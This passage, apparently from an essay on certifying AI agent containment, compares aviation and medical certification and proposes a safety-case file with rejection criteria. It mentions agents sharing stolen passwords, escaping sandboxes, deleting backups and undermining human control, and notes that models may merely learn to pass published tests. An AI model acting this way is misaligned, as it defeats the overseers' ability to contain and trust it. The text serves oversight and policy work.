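Levy and Perl offer DO-178, the aviation standard for flight software, as a precedent. They report that nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure in software certified under it. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because the software in both 737 MAX crashes did what its designers had specified. The specification itself was flawed, and checking software against its specification is a poor way to find such flaws. An AI certificate would have the same weakness if the agreed failure model left out something important, such as several agents sharing stolen passwords.

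Aviation has not worked out how to certify neural networks for its most critical uses. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center report that conventional methods have worked for selected applications up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. These methods are insufficient above that level, partly because no finite set of tests can prove a network correct for every input.

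Christensen and colleagues get around this for a simplified system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. They divide the possible situations into a fixed grid and compare the network's advice with the correct advice at every point. Wherever the network is wrong, an ordinary table overrides it. In the best designs, the network is right at 97 percent or more of the points, and the network and table together are right at all of them. Nobody could do this for an agent that reads delivery notes and error messages, because nobody can list everything it might read. The design still supports containment in general, because its safety comes from an ordinary component around the network rather than from trusting the network.

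DO-178C, the current version of the aviation software standard, assumes that software gives the same output for the same input, which AI models often don't. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) argues that the standard's rules for evidence can still apply to the documents that govern an AI system. Under those rules, evidence must support the claim it is cited for, agree with the rest of the file and hold up when reviewed by someone who did not produce it.

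*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the clearest case against certifying now. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks it is premature to talk about verifying and auditing safety claims, because the claims companies make about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the published tests.

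Cotra expects that the industry will eventually need shared standards, enforced internationally, but wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence first. Other developers could then copy what works, and readers could judge whether the evaluators were any good. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster development than company employees do, could also take part. METR's report on the intrusion partly met this aim by explaining its methods, though METR did not publish its prompts or code.

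A premature certificate could do harm if it led customers to give an agent broader access. A certificate could also go out of date if a provider changes its model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Medical regulation partly addresses this second problem. According to Zietsman, the US Food and Drug Administration has manufacturers specify in advance how an AI product may change and what level of performance would require a new submission.

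Cost is another objection. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that licensing AI models would concentrate power, and testing costs could have that effect. In the shop's example, four full retests a year cost $400,000, which is 0.08 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 20 percent for one with $2 million. New York avoids the problem by exempting smaller developers, but an escaped agent can do as much damage from a small company's servers as from a large one's.

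Cotra's objection is hard to answer for claims about a model's goals or future behavior. Many containment claims are simpler to check. For example, a reviewer can try each credential within the agent's reach to see whether it can delete the backup. It is harder to judge whether a sandbox will hold against a strong agent, so an approval should state which agents tried to get out, for how long and with what help. Limiting an approval to one installation avoids much of the dispute about measurement. The approval would also cost less if the operator removed dangerous access instead of paying for tests to show that the agent can't reach it.

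### A containment file

Lee and colleagues describe the safety case, the usual way to organise such an approval. It consists of claims, the evidence for them and arguments that connect the two. The shop might claim that its agent cannot destroy the order history. Its evidence would be a test in which no credential the agent could obtain was able to delete the backup, and another in which staff restored the database. The argument would be that lost orders can be recovered as long as one copy survives. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of approved cases, so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes.

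The file below is a proposal based on the engine rules and the agent incidents. No authority requires it.

| Document | Who supplies it | What would cause rejection |
|---|---|---|
| List of versions, tools, credentials and connections | Operator, with the model version from its provider | Something is running that the list omits, or the model is identified only as "latest" |
| Failure model | Operator | It leaves out agents that share what they find, or assumes that an agent will stop itself |
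| Definition of catastrophe | Operator's managers | They signed it after the engineers had counted the routes, or it ignores harm to outsiders |
| Map of routes and chains | Someone who did not build the system | The reviewer finds a working chain that is missing |
| Assumptions behind the sandbox | Sandbox vendor | The installation breaks one of them and nobody has tested the effect |
| Sandbox test record with full logs | Operator or a hired tester | It omits a failed run, leaves a crossing unexplained or doesn't show that the agent made a serious attempt |
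| Record of what left by permitted openings | Operator | Nobody can account for some of the data |
| Tests of backups, expiry dates and spending limits | Operator | A credential within the agent's reach can delete the backup, or the restored data is incomplete |
| Cut-off drill | Staff who would respond to a real failure | A credential still works after the operator's own time limit |
| Evidence of detection | Operator | Staff missed a simulated failure for longer than the sandbox test lasted |
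| Incident history | Operator, vendor and model provider | The reviewer learns of a relevant incident that the file omits |
| Remaining risks and exceptions | Operator's managers | A route to a catastrophe is missing, or the operator could practicably close it |
| Plan for changes and inspections | Operator | It names no event that would end the approval |

Besides reading the documents, the reviewer should spend a day repeating a few tests chosen without warning, such as the cut-off drill and the attempt to delete a backup, to check whether the documents describe the system that is actually running. The reviewer also needs the right to see raw logs and to publish the decision with its reasons, even if the operator redacts some details.

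It is less clear who would judge containment for a small company. The company could hire a security firm, but a firm that it pays and can replace has a weakness that Gyges sees in METR. An insurer that would have to cover the loss has a better reason to withhold approval. So does a payment service, which could refuse to connect to an agent without an approved file.

A careful reviewer would reject the shop's current file. The agent's published code could leak customers' details, and the file lists this route as an exception, guarded only by a developer's review. The exception is not justified, because the shop already knows it can close the route by moving the billing code into a separate service. It can then resubmit the file with tests of that service and a new map of routes.
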